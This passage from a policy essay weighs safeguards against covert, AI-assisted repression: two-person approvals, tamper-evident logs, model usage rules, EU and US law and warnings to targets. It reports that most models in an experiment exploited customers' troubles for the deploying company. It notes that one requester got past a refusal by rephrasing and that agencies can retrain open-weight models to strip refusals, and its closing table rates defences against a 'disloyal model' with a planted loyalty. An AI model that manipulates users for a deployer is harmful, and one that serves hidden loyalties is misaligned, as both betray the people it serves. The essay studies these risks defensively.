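Platforms need to treat some individuals differently, for example to stop a fraudster or hide a stalking victim's profile. A sensible rule would require every label, multiplier or special instruction that affects fewer than, say, 1,000 people to go through a single tool. The employee requesting one would have to give a reason and an end date.

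The request should then need approval from a second person, whom the system picks at random from another team. If an agency has recruited one of the 50 approvers, a corrupt request has a 2 percent chance of reaching that accomplice. Letting the requester choose the approver would remove most of this protection.

The tool also has to keep a log that shows whether anyone has tampered with it. Each entry can contain a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry changes every hash after it. If the company sends the latest hash to an outside body every day, it can't rewrite last month's entries undetected, and the hash reveals no names. Apple's public software log is also append-only. A dishonest company could still leave an exception out of the log from the start, so auditors should compare the log with the settings in force.

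Banerjee and Aarne recommend similar controls for AI models, along with insider-threat programmes. The approval tool requires no new cryptography and doesn't slow the service down. If a platform can add only one new safeguard against this threat, the tool is probably the best choice, because it covers every user and nobody has to know who is at risk.

It works much less well against the owner, who can pressure both approvers or have engineers build a second tool. The main protection then is that some engineers may talk. With the leak risk assumed earlier, a secret shared by 20 people has a 2 percent chance of coming out within a year. If a safe reporting channel made each person ten times as likely to speak up, the chance would rise to 18 percent.

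Such a channel should lead to someone management can't dismiss. The European Commission runs anonymous reporting tools for breaches of the DSA and the AI Act, and an EU directive protects people who report breaches of data protection law, among other laws. But the directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, so an engineer who reveals a secret security order may have no protection.

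### Rules for the model

Companies can also train a model to refuse. In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI rules out persecution and mass surveillance, and promises not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion" or manipulation. Burying one journalist's work would be a clear case of targeted exclusion. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values. The most basic is faithfulness to human intent within limits that OpenAI sets.

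The last condition matters when the owner is the attacker. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, models should follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, rather than pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. OpenAI has reasonable grounds for this, since it would otherwise be deciding moral questions for everyone. But the arrangement restrains developers and users much more than it restrains OpenAI, which is trusted to keep its own promises about its conduct.

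Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows businesses that deploy Claude to limit what it does for users, but not to turn it against users' basic interests, for example by manipulating them. Anthropic also notes in the constitution that rulers who seized power illegitimately have needed many people to cooperate, and asks Claude to refuse as some of those people did. This fits covert repression well, since the Stasi relied on clerks and teachers who could have refused. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* reports that Anthropic's usage policy also prohibits profiling and surveillance without consent.

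Written rules are weak evidence of what a model will do. In the customer service experiment described earlier, most models exploited customers' troubles once a company told them what to promote. Models also refuse inconsistently. The Chinese police academy student got past a refusal by rephrasing the request. An assessor should therefore ask a developer for results from tests in which the deployer acts against users, and whether those tests included reworded requests and long conversations.

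Better detection may help more than stricter refusals. Pundyk and colleagues at the Citizen Lab suggest that companies stop relying on obvious keywords and look for combinations of activities. Collecting social media posts, locating people, inferring their politics and listing their vulnerabilities can each have an innocent purpose. A user who does all four for the same people probably deserves a closer look. A journalist investigating an extremist group might show the same pattern, so human reviewers would have to distinguish that work from preparation for repression.

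An AI company's safeguards don't work when an agency runs an open-weight model on its own computers, because the company can't see the requests and so can't refuse them, flag combinations of them or ban the account. The agency can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Mali's surveillance platform already runs on local models. Rules for the model may slow an agency down or make it settle for a weaker model, but an assessor should not count on them to stop an agency that has its own engineers and computers.

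### Notice, reasons and complaints in European law

The DSA gives users in the European Union several ways to challenge a platform's decisions. If a platform removes or demotes a post or suspends an account, Article 17 generally requires it to tell the user the facts and the rule behind the decision, whether software made the decision, and how to appeal. Danny Mekić won damages because X had restricted his account without such an explanation.

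A user then has at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform can't rely only on software to decide the complaint. The user can also go to a certified dispute settlement body, though its decisions don't bind the platform. This second step is valuable because it avoids what happened to the pastor in Pankow, whose complaint went to an office the Stasi controlled.

After a warning, platforms must also temporarily stop processing complaints from anyone who frequently files clearly unfounded ones, which could help against outsiders. Someone with a thousand new accounts can avoid this restriction if the platform considers each account separately, so moderators should check whether complaints about the same person share a source.

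Bekavac and Mayer describe two more duties. Platforms must explain the main factors in their recommendations in plain language, and the largest must offer at least one feed that doesn't use profiling. Selma could use such a feed to check whether a colleague's post had disappeared from her usual one. Switching feeds wouldn't restore her own reach, because her followers would have to switch too.

These duties help most when a platform makes an honest mistake. If a crude filter or an overworked moderator gets a decision wrong, the company can explain and reverse it. But a dishonest owner can send no notice, and a penalty learned by a ranking model may never appear in the company's records as a decision about Selma. When a national authority orders a platform to act against illegal content, the DSA also lets that authority decide when the platform tells the user.

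Enforcement has so far focused on other matters. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. In October 2025 the Commission did preliminarily find that Facebook and Instagram made appeals ineffective, because users couldn't explain their side or attach evidence. The clearest ruling on hidden restriction still came from Mekić's own lawsuit.

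### Data rights, the ban on manipulation and their exceptions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets Selma ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about her. The company normally has a month to reply, or up to three in complex cases. The reply should include any labels attached to her account, so she should ask for those explicitly. If software alone makes a decision about her with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing her a loan, she can usually also demand a review by a person and an explanation of how the software reached the decision.

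An access request works best against insiders and errors, because both leave data that the company has no reason to hide. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. This could make it harder for someone like Selma to gather evidence for a dispute.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort someone's behaviour, if this seriously impairs the person's ability to decide and is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to similar effect. These bans could apply to an assistant that pushed Selma into abandoning an asylum appeal. They probably wouldn't apply to an airline's chatbot that cost her part of a refund, because the harm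 would be too small. In either case, she would need evidence that she may not be able to get.

The Act's wider duties for high-risk systems cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits, where an attacker could seriously harm Selma. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Until the duties apply, the services that can most directly limit what she does will have fewer obligations under the Act than originally planned.

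National security is a large exception to all of this. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or security purposes. The GDPR doesn't cover the national security activities of member states, and governments can restrict the rights it grants in order to protect security. A commercial assistant that an agency has interfered with still isn't used exclusively for security, so the company that runs it may be breaking the law. But to prove this, a user would have to ask for records that the state might be entitled to withhold.

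American laws on frontier AI were written to address disasters and offer little protection to a single victim of covert repression. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, focuses on risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Under it, a company would have to report tampering with a model's parameters that physically injured someone, but not tampering that ended Selma's career. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect in January 2027, follow a similar approach. All three laws might help a little by making developers describe their safety practices, including, in California, how they protect unreleased models from unauthorised changes.

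### Warning people who never used the product

Apple and Google already warn users they believe a government has targeted. Apple warns about spyware of the kind that governments buy, and Google warns about attempts to break into accounts. Neither company explains exactly what it saw, because attackers could use the details to avoid detection. Apple also doesn't name the government it suspects.

Such a warning gives Selma a good reason to have her phone examined, even if it includes no details. Attackers can forge these warnings, so she should sign in to her account directly and check for the message there instead of following a link.

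Warning targets is harder for AI companies, because someone an agency profiles with Claude may never have used it, and Anthropic may have no account or address to write to. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, but they may have no contact with an exile in another country either. Pundyk and colleagues therefore recommend warning whole communities, in languages and formats their members can understand. A notice to Uyghur organisations abroad could describe the approach an operator used without publishing a list of targets, and it would also reach people the company didn't know about.

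If a broad warning tells 10,000 people that a government is watching their community, some will be frightened into silence, as the government would want, even though most are not individual targets. The notice should therefore give the estimated number of people affected, describe what the company observed and name somewhere to get help.

The researchers also want companies to report transnational repression as a separate category, because it can currently get lost in reports on domestic surveillance or influence operations. They ask for standardised reporting, since outsiders can't assess what a company has found if it publishes nothing. They also ask companies to preserve evidence. A company that bans an operator and then deletes the conversations may destroy the best record the victims will ever have of what was done to them. The researchers base these requests on the UN's guiding principles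 on business and human rights, which courts can't enforce directly. According to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had not responded publicly as of 8 November.

### Psychological torture without a cell

The worst cases may amount to torture under international law. In a 2020 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Nils Melzer, then the UN's special rapporteur on torture, described psychological torture as the deliberate infliction of severe mental suffering without the use of severe physical pain. He argued that the deciding factor is the victim's powerlessness, which can exist outside a prison if someone else controls enough of the victim's life. This counters one objection to classifying Zersetzung as torture, which is that its victims were not in custody.

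Melzer also warned of "cybertorture", the use of digital technology to cause severe mental suffering through methods such as intimidation, surveillance, public shaming and the manipulation or deletion of information. He noted that states, companies and organised criminals could all do this. Under the UN's convention against torture, however, an act is torture only if a public official carries it out or at least consents to it, and if it has a purpose such as punishment or intimidation.

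A missed deadline and a locked bank account would fall far short of torture, though the decade in which the Stasi destroyed Herr P.'s career and family might qualify. Melzer's report doesn't bind any court, and a prosecutor would still have to show who was responsible, which covert repression is meant to hide.

Even a victim with proof may find that no court will hear the case. Anstis and Michaelsen's *How to Combat Transnational Repression* (Citizen Lab, 2026) identifies three obstacles: the immunity of foreign states, the territorial limits of courts' powers and governments' wish to stay on good terms with one another. Selma could more easily sue the platform that mishandled her account than the government that sent the false complaints. The paper proposes clarifying that states' human rights duties extend across borders, strengthening UN review and responding in the same way whichever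 country is responsible. Without a consistent response, a democracy might overlook an ally's campaign against people who have taken refuge there.

### When the state itself is the attacker

On most foreign platforms, Selma's old government can act only as an outsider or through an insider. Safeguards against outsiders and insiders work about as well against its agents as against anyone else's.

A state that can compel the company can defeat safeguards that may stop other attackers. Requiring two approvals fails if both approvers have to obey the same order. Statements of reasons and warnings fail if the order also requires secrecy, and access rights fail where security exceptions let the company withhold the answer. Usage policies fail if the state can order changes to them or runs its own model. Complaints to a regulator fail if the state controls the regulator.

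The protections most likely to survive are those that the state can't switch off with one secret order. Under non-targetability, the company must change something for many users or involve other companies before it can reach Selma, and either step makes discovery more likely. Auditors in another country can keep the hashes of a log. Selma can use services from companies under different governments, keep her evidence abroad and stay in touch with colleagues who would notice if she disappeared from their feeds. These measures can't stop a determined state, but they can force it to act more openly or take greater risks.

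The table rates each safeguard against each attacker. "State" means one that can compel the owner.

| Safeguard | Owner | State | Insider | Outsider | Disloyal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targetability | Partial: changes reach many users | Partial: may need orders to several companies | Strong | Weak: planted pages still reach the assistant | Fails if the model recognises the user's words |
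| Proof of ranking | Partial: covers the formula, not hidden inputs | Partial, for the same reason | Strong against undeclared changes | Fails: false complaints can trigger published rules | Fails: proves only that the disloyal model ran |
| Two approvals and a tamper-evident log | Weak: the owner can pressure both approvers | Fails under a secret order, though outside hashes may survive | Strong | Partial: helps trace complaints | Fails after release; may stop an unapproved version |
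| Whistleblower channels | Partial | Weak: the person may face prosecution | Partial | Weak | Partial, if an employee knows who planted the loyalty |
| Model rules and misuse detection | Weak: the owner writes them | Fails for models the state runs itself | Partial | Partial: rewording can defeat refusals | Fails |
| Reasons and complaints | Weak if the owner is dishonest | Fails where the state can delay notice or control appeals | Partial | Partial: works if a person reviews the whole exchange | Weak: there may be no recorded decision |
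| Data rights and the manipulation ban | Partial: evidence is hard to get | Fails where security exceptions apply | Partial | Weak | Weak: the data may not show the cause |
| Warnings to targets | Fails: the owner won't warn | Fails if the state forbids them | Partial | Strong if the company detects the attack | Weak |
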